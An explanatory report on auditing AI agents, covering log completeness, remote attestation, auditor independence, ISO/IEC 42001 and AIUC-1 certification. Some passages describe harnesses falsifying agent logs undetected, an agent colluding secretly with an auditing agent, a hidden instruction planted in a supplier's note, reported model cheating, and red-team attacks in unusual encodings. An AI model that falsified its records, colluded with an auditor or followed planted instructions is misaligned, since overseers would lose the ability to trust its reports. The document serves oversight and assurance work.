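*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a rule from accountants' assurance engagements. Before accepting an engagement, an accountant checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Similarly, a claim about an agent is auditable only if the auditor can get the required records and someone has fixed four things before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and a named writer for each, and the decision rule. The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so an auditor can determine that it is not auditable without examining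 any logs.

Suppose the online shop with the refund agent advertises that "a person approves every large refund". An auditable version could look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 4: before refunds for one order exceed €200 in total, a signed-in employee must approve the order number, the new total and the recipient |
| Actions and period | All refunds the agent paid through the web chat in March 2026 |
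| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent's software); approval log (a server run by the shop's security team); payment log (the payment provider) |
| Decision rule | Supported if the payment log is complete and every large refund has a matching earlier approval; contradicted if one has none and the approval log is complete; otherwise undecidable |

This rule is narrower than the advertisement because it leaves out the telephone line, store credit and all other months. Setting the rule in advance matters because a shop that wrote it after reading the logs could exclude an awkward refund.

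### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Suppose the payment log lists 140 orders with large refunds, all issued from an account that only the agent can use. The auditor looks up each one in the approval log and finds an earlier approval for the same order, total and recipient. If the payment log is complete for March, these matches support the claim. The records still don't show whether the employees read what they approved.

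Suppose one refund of €480 lacks the server approval that the policy requires. The agent's log contains a note that an employee clicked "OK" in the chat window, but the agent's software wrote that note itself. If the approval log is complete, this one refund contradicts the claim, even if the auditor never checks the other 139. In Zhao's worked example, about an agent that sends emails, the claim fails for the same reason. Zhao cites a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

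The approval must also include the exact payment details, as OWASP's draft Level 2 rules require. If the server stored only order numbers, an auditor could not rule out that the agent had raised an amount after approval, and so could not call the claim supported.

Finally, suppose the approval server lost an hour of its log, including the time of the €480 refund. The refund may have been approved, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should return "undecidable", name the missing record and report its loss as a separate fault. This distinguishes missing evidence from a defect, as the undetermined ratings in AgentStripes do.

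A single missing field can make a whole class of policies impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if no record has a field for the approver, nobody can decide whether the agent followed an approval policy, however many events the log contains.

The undecidable verdict gives a company a reason to lose records that would show a violation. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence, but leaves the question open. A customer could settle it by contract, for instance by treating a lost approval log as a failure.

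### Valid signatures on an incomplete log

Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the links after it. A signature shows which key signed the entries.

Neither chained fingerprints nor signatures protect against the software failing to record an action. If the agent pays refunds A, B and C but its software records only A and C, the entry for C contains the fingerprint of the entry for A, so the chain is unbroken and the signatures are valid.

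Zhao turns this into a short proof by comparing two versions of March that leave identical records. In one, the agent paid only A and C, both with approval. In the other, it also paid B without approval and left that payment out of its log. An auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in one case and "contradicted" in the other, so "undecidable" is the only safe answer. Better signatures don't help, because they are equally valid in both versions.

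An auditor can check an AI agent's log against a record of the agent's actions that the audited company doesn't write, such as an outside record of payments. A payment missing from the log is an omission, and a logged refund with no matching payment may be made up. If staff share the agent's payment account, though, an extra payment might be theirs, and the auditor can't tell until another record shows who made it.

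Zhao invented the email example for teaching and has not tested the method, but there is experimental evidence about the logs. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run agents, call tools for them and write their logs. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false logs passed the hash chain's check. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

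Logs can also be incomplete without anyone meaning to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains more than one tool call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar rule, 19 of the 28 SWE-agent logs in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Reading logs more carefully helps little in detecting alterations. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked models and people to identify the altered logs. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. A majority vote of the human readers caught 37% of the altered logs.

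The researchers then added a "second writer", consisting of two programs that ran outside the harness. One logged all traffic with the model, and the other logged which processes started and which files changed. A script compared these logs with the harness's log in both directions. In 84 new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the script detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms.

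They also tried a harder scenario, in which failing test results were changed to passing ones before they reached either the model or the log of its traffic. The traffic log therefore contained the false results too, but the process log still held the failed test's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 cases.

The experiments were small, with tasks of at most seven minutes. Whoever ran the sandbox also owned the ledger and could rewrite it. To check for tampering, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which matched the ledger exactly.

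For refunds, the payment provider already acts as a second writer because it keeps its own records. Email gateways and banks can do the same. A second writer is harder to find for actions inside a company's own systems, such as an agent reading a customer's file. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, would require records in which omissions can be detected and which outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. Speed is not much of an obstacle. When Nian and colleagues checked each action before it ran and wrote a tamper-evident record, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

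### Proving which code was running

A payment log shows that money left, but not which software sent it. The shop could have release 2.3 assessed and then run release 2.4. A signed agent log would not reveal the change, because a signature proves which key signed the record but not which program held the key (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*).

Remote attestation is meant to fill this gap. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general design, which has three main steps:

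1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next before starting it. Built-in code measures the program that loads the operating system, which then measures the operating system, and so on. A changed file produces a different fingerprint.
2. **Signature.** The verifier sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs the measurements together with that number, so the machine can't reuse an old proof. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
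3. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with approved values. A customer or regulator decides what to do with the result.

Language models usually run on graphics chips, so the proof has to cover those chips too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor signs a measurement of the software and the NVIDIA chip supplies its own report. The model files need a further check. The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) stores their expected fingerprints in the measured software, which loads only files that match. This lets a verifier confirm which model is running without seeing its weights.

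This could also connect a test result to the product in use. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running a benchmark on protected hardware and certifying the score together with a fingerprint of the weights. A server can later prove that it has loaded the same weights. The shop would need to fingerprint its system prompt and tools too, since changing them could raise the failure rate without changing the weights.

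Basic remote attestation shows what a machine loaded, but not what it then computed. To link the attestation to a particular refund, the machine must include a fingerprint of the outcome in the data it signs. Sokolov tried this on an emulated security chip. The verifier accepted a genuine proof and detected a simulated change of model, a reused proof and a forged outcome. The trial shows that the steps work together, but an emulator provides no hardware protection.

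Remote attestation would not have fixed SWE-agent's logs either. Dai and colleagues ran the harness exactly as released, so its measurement would have matched the approved value even though it was dropping tool calls from the logs.

Many customers can't get hardware proofs yet. Google and Amazon rent out machines that can produce them but don't offer them through their main services for running AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't document offering them, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). *Beyond Training* estimates that if the law required these proofs, providers could supply them within two to three years.

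### A grant review with a hardware proof

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies remote attestation to a public agency's use of a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want to know that the agency used the model and rubric it had approved.

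In this design, the agency takes a fingerprint of the submitted file, strips out hidden text in case it contains instructions to the model, and takes a fingerprint of the cleaned version. The model scores that version in a protected environment, isolated from the machine's operator. The environment signs a bundle containing the fingerprints, the measurement of the model and rubric, the time, and the scores with their justifications. A human panel makes the funding decision.

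An auditor with the bundle can make five checks:

- The signature traces back to the chip manufacturer.
- The measurement matches a public list of approved fingerprints.
- The output has not changed.
- The original file is the one the applicant submitted.
- The timestamp comes from a trusted authority and predates the dispute.

These checks establish a lot about the procedure but very little about the quality of the decision. Bicakci states explicitly that a badly trained model would still produce valid proofs. The proofs would also be valid if the rubric favoured a certain style of proposal, or if the model had learned from its training data to prefer famous universities. The agency needs separate evidence on each of these problems, such as a comparison with expert reviewers or a test of whether the score changes with the applicant's institution.

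The procedure has two weak points. The cleaning happens outside the protected environment, so faulty software could drop a page of the proposal and the bundle would still pass all five checks. An auditor can catch this by cleaning the original file again and comparing the fingerprints. It would be harder to catch an agency that scored the same proposal five times and kept only the result it liked, because each bundle would be genuine and none of the checks counts the runs. The evidence can therefore be incomplete, as a log can, even when every signature is valid.

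If the agency alone maintains the approved list, the agency defines the standard it is judged by. Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian.

Finally, someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to forge proofs. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this by extracting signing keys from fully updated servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as out of scope. Because the attacks require direct access to the machine, *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes guarded data centres as more resistant. A proof from a large cloud provider's data centre therefore deserves more trust than one from a server in the audited company's own office.

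### Grading the audit itself

Good records don't help much if the auditor has the same blind spots as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading each audit of an agent from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's technology shares with the agent | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
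| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, tools and hosting | Nothing; it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Tampering by the agent |
| 2 | An outside firm paid by the company | At most a cloud provider | Later tampering by the operator or provider |
| 3 | A body appointed and paid by a third party, such as a regulator | No trained component | Fabrication before anyone signs the record |

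The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it relies on the company's own model and the agent's own reports. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that defeating one safeguard is enough to get an undeserved pass. A captured auditor will approve a system whatever the findings, a model shared with the agent misses what the agent missed, and altered evidence can support a false conclusion.

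Adding auditors that use similar technology doesn't help much. If the misses of *n* auditors have a correlation of ρ, the auditors are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agent's tools and permissions, maps who pays and controls whom, compares the technology on each side, grades the records, and tests the agent's behaviour. A named human then signs the opinion, and the report includes all three grades. If a company won't disclose what its technology is based on, the grade on the second scale can't go above 1.

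To see what the grades imply, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how well different audits would detect faults in an agent that checks invoices. The faults were a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice, a log rewritten afterwards, and secret coordination between the agent and an auditing agent. The last column gives each audit's chance of catching and reporting the fault it handles worst.

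| Audit | Three grades | Lowest | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

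The internal team in the top row does slightly better on the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice, at 5.9% each. That figure comes almost entirely from two assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that a second agent from the same family shares the causes of 90% of the agent's misses, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of the misses. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%.

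They warn against quoting these figures as detection rates for a real system. With other plausible inputs, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% under a less generous assumption about the outside firm's technology. The 0% follows directly from the assumption that ordinary logs never reveal a rewritten log or secret coordination, and doesn't depend on those inputs. They have not yet tested the protocol by planting faults in real agents.

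Even within the model, the lowest grade can be a poor guide to how much an audit catches. The internal team with different technology gets a 1 and would fail the proposed high-risk minimum, yet in the worst case it catches more than an audit that just meets that minimum. A customer should therefore ask for all three grades, and can reasonably give more weight to the technology and the evidence than to whether the auditor is external.

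The evidence grade also leaves out coverage, because it depends on who could have altered a record and not on how much the record contains. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that takes fingerprints of web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. Signing, witnessing and attesting a fingerprint would not show that it covered the whole page. The protocol therefore requires each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out. SWE-agent's logs could not have met that requirement, since the software kept no trace of the replies it had rejected.

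## Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to organisations, whereas the assessments so far examined particular AI systems and their records. A certificate means an independent auditor is satisfied that the company manages its work with AI as the standard requires, but the auditor may never have used the company's chatbot.

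Assessors examine the company's "AI management system". ISO (2023) defines a management system as the parts of an organisation that establish policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them, so the term does not refer to a piece of software. For the online shop with the refund agent, the system would include an AI policy approved by top management, named people responsible for each task, a procedure for assessing risks, internal audits and a way of correcting mistakes. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply the standard. CEN, a European standards body, adopted the text unchanged in March 2026, but a certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act.

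### Scope, risks and the Statement of Applicability

The company first sets the scope of its management system, which can be the whole company or one part of it. If the shop chose "AI for customer service in the web chat", the certificate would not cover the refund tool on its telephone line. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the shop rents its language model from another company, it must also consider that dependence in its risk assessment.

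ISO requires the company to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The company then assesses its risks and selects controls to reduce them. It must also carry out an impact assessment covering effects on individuals, groups and societies. For example, the shop's risk assessment might concentrate on money lost to fraud, while its impact assessment should consider whether the agent turns down valid refund requests more often when customers write poor English.

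The results go into the Statement of Applicability, a document that lists the necessary controls and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. ISO provides a list of reference controls in an annex. A company can leave out the ones it doesn't need and add its own. A few entries in the shop's statement might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written AI policy | Included | Every agent needs the same basic limits |
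| Testing before each release | Included | A new prompt or model could change how the agent handles refunds |
| Human approval of large refunds | Added by the shop | Fraudulent or mistaken payments |
| Checks on training data | Excluded | The shop does not train models |

An auditor could challenge the last entry if the shop had started to fine-tune its model on old customer chats.

### The two-stage audit

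Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all kinds of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, has combined the two in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which shows how an audit has to proceed.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. It then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. A company can therefore earn certification without showing the certifier its source code.

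In stage 1, the auditors review the management system's design on paper, including the AI policy and risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for the full audit. This typically takes one or two days, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The auditors point out anything that could later become a nonconformity, so the company can fix it.

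In stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch processes and read documents and records to confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The certification rules list only these methods and, unlike NIST's template, don't include testing. They allow other methods, so an auditor could send hostile messages to the refund agent, but doesn't have to.

The auditors also check only a sample of the records. ISO (2015) states in the general rules that an audit is therefore "not a guarantee of 100 % conformity", and the auditors must tell the client this at the closing meeting. The rules require "appropriate sampling" but don't specify a sample size. If an auditor picks 20 release records at random from a large archive and finds no faults, up to about 14% of the records could still be faulty, by the same formula used for clean tests of a model.

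### Major and minor nonconformities

The auditors must grade each nonconformity as major or minor. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Brand Compliance's *Nonconformities within the management system* gives the example of a company that carries out no internal audits. A minor nonconformity, such as a single training record that someone forgot to file, does not affect that ability. Several minor nonconformities on the same issue can add up to a major one.

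A company can receive its certificate while minor nonconformities are still open, provided the certifier has accepted its plan for fixing them. If a nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify the fix before issuing the certificate.

This leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. One questioner pointed out to European Accreditation that the 2011 rules treated a failure to meet any requirement of the management standard as major, and wanted such failures to count as major again, even if nobody could show that they affected the results. In another case that European Accreditation published, a certifier had reserved "major" for findings with "crucial impact" on the system's objectives. The reply was that this did not match the official definition. A certifier that wants to please its clients has a reason to prefer a narrow definition of "major".

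### One nonconformity from finding to closure

Suppose the shop's procedure requires a signed impact assessment before every release of the refund agent. During stage 2, which ends on 13 March, an auditor samples six of the year's 14 releases and finds that three of the six have no assessment.

| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Finding | The auditor cites the requirement, lists the three releases and grades the nonconformity as major, because there is significant doubt that the shop controls the process |
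| 2 April | Cause | The shop discovers that engineers can publish a release without an assessment |
| 20 April | Correction | The shop assesses release 2.3, the only one of the three still in use |
| 4 May | Corrective action | The shop changes its publishing tool to block any release without a signed assessment |
| 22 June | Verification | The auditor checks the four releases since the change and watches an engineer try, and fail, to publish one without an assessment |
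| 1 July | Decision | A person at the certifier who did not take part in the audit reviews the file and grants the certificate |
| By 1 July of the next year | Surveillance | The auditors check whether the fix still works |

The correction deals with the missing assessment, while the corrective action removes the cause so the problem doesn't come back. The auditor must leave the diagnosis and solution to the shop. If the certifier had been unable to verify the fix by 13 September, six months after the end of stage 2, it would have had to repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

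This is a proper closure, and the shop is better run as a result. But the agent might still pay out a large refund in four small parts. The auditor verified that each release has an assessment, but not that the assessment found the important risks. A good auditor would read a few assessments and ask how the shop had tested the agent, and might discover the flaw.

### The certificate and the next three years

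The certificate lists the company's name and location, the scope, the edition of the standard, the expiry date and the version of the Statement of Applicability. A customer can therefore ask the company for that version and see which controls it left out. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or suggest that the certifier has approved one.

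A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier conducts a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the certification decision, and a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits take about a third as long as the initial audit, often two to five days or more, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. That implies an initial audit of roughly six to 15 days. The auditors review earlier nonconformities, complaints, internal audits and changes, but may sample the controls rather than recheck them all. If a company persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses an audit, the certifier must suspend the certificate.

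Between audits, the company has to report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner, new sites or a major change to its processes. The rules don't include a new AI model among their examples. If the shop replaced the model behind its refund agent and followed its own change procedure, the certificate would stay valid. The aviation rules for software tools, by contrast, require a tool to be qualified again after it is changed.

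### Who checks the certifiers

ISO published the AI-specific rules for certifiers in July 2025, a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001. Some accreditation bodies started accrediting certifiers before then. Canada's first accredited certifier was accredited under a draft of the rules and then had to move to the final text, according to IAF (2025), the international association of accreditation bodies.

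ISO (2025) requires each auditor to have at least four years of experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, though the wording could also mean one year on top of the four. Auditors also need at least 24 hours of training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Lead auditors normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until 2027 they can substitute three information security audits, which is understandable while the standard is new. A year of work related to AI seems very little for judging how a leading developer manages its risks, although the team as a whole must be competent in the types of AI it audits.

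ISO/IEC 42006 includes rules for calculating the length of an audit, so the certifier can't shorten it to win a client. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* lists the main factors as headcount, the organisation's complexity and its role, such as developing AI or only using it. Headcount is an imperfect measure of risk, since 30 people can run an agent that millions of customers use.

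The company under audit pays the certifier, which ISO acknowledges as a potential threat to impartiality. To reduce the threat, the rules forbid certifiers to advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may, however, teach public courses with generic content and check whether a client is ready before the audit.

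Checking can be hard to distinguish from advising. BSI (2025), a large certifier, advertised a "voluntary and advisory" pre-certification assessment of a client's "scope, readiness, and capability". The rules allow this if its only purpose is to determine the scope of the audit and the client's readiness for it. BSI's staff would break the rules if they told the client how to fix its risk assessment. The later allegations against the compliance company Delve concern a failure to keep these kinds of roles separate.

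Accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow the rules. In the United States, the accreditation body ANAB applies both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001*. A certifier can have several accreditations. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had obtained its third for ISO/IEC 42001, after British and Dutch ones. A customer given a certificate should check that the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular, and can often look up the certificate. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, for example, lets anyone search by company or certificate number.

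### Anthropic's certificate

ANAB, for example, accredited the certifier Schellman, which in turn certified Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced the certification of "our AI management system" on 13 January 2025, nearly six months before ISO published the final rules for certifiers.

Anthropic states in its announcement that Schellman certified the company and its management system. It does not quote the scope there, but refers readers to the certificate on its Trust Center website. It comes closest to listing the activities covered when it describes its policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) adds the name of the legal entity but not the scope. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and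 directs users of its consumer products to another page. That may be because business customers are the ones who ask for certificates. A reader can't tell from these pages whether the scope includes the free version of Claude.

Anthropic also writes that the framework includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The certification supports the claim that Anthropic has a process for testing and monitoring its models. It does not show that Schellman tested Claude and found that it behaves as intended. The announcement includes no model names, test results or failure rates. Nor does it state how many nonconformities the auditors found or whether any minor ones were still open.

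Evidence that a model behaves badly, such as the cheating that peralice observed in Anthropic's Fable 5.2, need not contradict the certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on cheating. An auditor could record a nonconformity only if Anthropic had failed to meet a requirement, for example by skipping a mandatory test in its own procedure.

### The dispute over certifying processes

Critics object that a certificate for a process provides little evidence about the resulting system, and that customers may mistake it for a product guarantee. Some marketing makes that mistake more likely. Salesforce announced "ISO 42001 accreditation for Agentforce, Einstein (AI Platform) and Slack AI", although accreditation is for certifiers and the standard covers management systems. A certificate can cover work on named products without certifying the products themselves. BSI claims in its brochure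 that certification signals adherence to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 cannot show that, because the standard sets minimum requirements for management and lets the company set many of its own standards for AI use.

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (July 2026), Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues built on this criticism to argue for a different kind of certificate. They say that companies that invest in safety can't prove it to outsiders, so buyers discount every company's claims and careful companies get no reward. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

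The researchers compared ten existing instruments and scored each as "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. These are some of the scores:

| Instrument | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Lifecycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | None |
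| IEEE CertifAIEd, an ethics certification | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |

They conclude that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. A company could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a useless product. They propose that independent bodies certify the outcomes of deployed systems at several levels, with higher levels requiring stronger evidence of benefit. ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the baseline.

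Papakonstantinou and colleagues are right about what is missing, but their comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. They scored the instruments from documents and put their reasons in a separate annex. The text mentions eight dimensions, but the table has seven. The score of "none" for market signal is also doubtful, since companies advertise these certificates and customers increasingly rely on them, according to *ISO 42001 Explained* by DQS, which sells the certificates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves cite SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how service companies protect data, as a success because large buyers began to demand it. SOC 2 examines controls, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does, so buyers evidently respond to certificates that don't measure outcomes.

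The paper appeared under the Digital Trust Council's name, and one of its 17 authors lists the Council as her affiliation. It contains no conflict-of-interest statement. The authors write that they do not endorse a specific scheme, but an organisation concerned with digital trust could gain influence or income if their proposal succeeded.

Defenders of management certification reply that a product test covers one version at one time. ISO describes certification as a demonstration that a management system can consistently achieve its policy and objectives. An auditor who finds test results for every sampled release, and sees that the organisation fixed the problems they revealed, has evidence that a single product test cannot provide and some reason to expect the same care with future releases.

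This is a good argument for checking the process, but it depends heavily on the policies and objectives the company sets for itself. A shop could fully comply with a policy of testing each release with ten friendly messages. The rules offer some protection, because auditors must determine whether the company has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for and whether it has achieved its objectives. An auditor can do little with an objective like "improve trust in our AI". If the objective is that fewer than one in 1,000 large refunds go out without approval, the auditor has to look for evidence of the actual rate. A customer should therefore ask for the company's AI objectives as well as its certificate.

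Papakonstantinou and colleagues offer no data on whether certified companies have fewer AI incidents than similar companies without a certificate, though such data would help to settle the dispute. The two kinds of certificate can be used together, because ISO's rules for certifiers allow a product certification scheme to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its assessors can then spend their time on the product instead of repeating the same checks.

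## Certifying an AI agent: AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for an AI agent itself, whereas an organisation can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without an auditor trying its chatbot. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in July 2025. A company whose agent passes can buy insurance that covers harm the agent causes, which is why "underwriting" is in the name. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags, and that companies with certified agents could likewise get better terms. He presented insurance as a third way of making AI companies careful, besides regulation and voluntary promises.

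### What the standard requires

The edition of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC reproduces it in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
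| B. Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority |
| C. Safety | 12 | Test the system before deploying it |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Name an approver for each kind of change |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks |

Each requirement comes with controls, the specific things a company does to meet it. Limebear counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. AIUC lists the core controls under "should" and the supplemental ones under "may", whereas ETSI uses "should" only for recommendations.

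The requirements depend partly on what the agent can do, so some apply to a voice agent but not to a text agent. At least five requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving users a way to pause or stop the agent. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, so the online shop's refund agent could be certified without it, even though it was the one safeguard the shop's own criterion required.

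The company under assessment supplies three kinds of evidence: records of its operations, legal and governance policies, and proof of technical safeguards, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a customer-service agent. Six requirements also call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. AIUC uses an unauthorised refund to explain how these fit together:

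| What the assessor checks | Evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use only approved tools | Authorisation and validation settings | D003.1 |
| Transactions have limits | Rate or value limits | D003.2 |
| The company can see what the agent did | Tool-call records | D003.3 |
| A person approves sensitive actions (supplemental) | Approval workflow | D003.4 |
| The agent stays within its authority under attack | Outside test of tool calls | D004.1 |

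An auditor could accept the shop's €200 threshold as a transaction limit under D003.2, even though the agent can get around it by splitting refunds. The outside test would expose that flaw only if the tester tried splitting refunds, and AIUC's text doesn't specifically require testers to do so.

The evidence is weakest in the Society domain. Its two core controls call for test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the shop could hand over its supplier's report. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind Safety and Society because documents alone can satisfy some of their controls. In the July edition, that warning applies more to Society, since three of the Safety requirements require outside tests.

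### A new edition every quarter

AIUC revises the standard each quarter with a group of security leaders and researchers who advise on and review the changes. The group had grown to about 250 people when AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani described it in *The Trust Gap in AI*, an interview on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded. In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC merged two requirements into similar ones.

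The July edition added two requirements that matter most for coding agents. Under A008, a company should detect passwords, access keys and other secrets when users paste them into a prompt, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and securely store the ones the agent needs. B010 covers the code itself. For example, the agent should favour database queries that resist common attacks, use established login components instead of writing its own, and avoid risky software packages. One suggested safeguard is to check that a package exists before adding it to a project. This is sensible because models sometimes generate names of packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious software under those names.

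Quarterly revision suits a fast-changing technology, but auditors check the controls only once a year. It isn't clear whether a coding agent certified in June 2026 must meet the two new requirements before its next annual audit. A buyer comparing two certificates therefore needs to know which edition each agent was certified against.

### From scoping to certificate

An engagement begins by setting the scope, which is normally one product. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) recommends that companies with several agents start with the riskiest, such as those with the most autonomy or the most sensitive data. Schellman, which also certified Anthropic's management system, was the first auditor AIUC accredited.

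AIUC's staff then compare the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and help it fill the gaps. For the shop, this might mean writing a plan for harmful outputs and adding a limit on total refunds per order. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks. Dattani told Security & GRC Decoded that companies often need about six months to prepare first.

Next, AIUC tests the agent by attacking it. In the same interview, Dattani's colleague David Meyer said that each test scenario combines a risk, such as leaking customer data, with a type of attack, such as hiding the request in an unusual encoding. AIUC estimates how often the agent would meet each scenario in real use, runs enough prompts to reach what Meyer called "statistical significance", and grades the answers.

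However, "statistical significance" doesn't define a pass mark, and none of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate, so a reader cannot tell how many attacks may succeed before an agent fails. AIUC also used its own judgement to estimate the mix of scenarios, and a determined attacker won't follow that mix.

Before AIUC decides on the certificate, the company can fix weaknesses that the tests reveal. That makes the product safer, but it also means a product that passes may have failed earlier tests. If AIUC reran only the scenarios that had failed, the company could pass by blocking only those attacks. A good report would include the results from before and after the fixes, and show whether the later tests used new scenarios.

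An accredited firm audits the policies and safeguards, including the code and settings that control the agent. BSI also offers this audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains that the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

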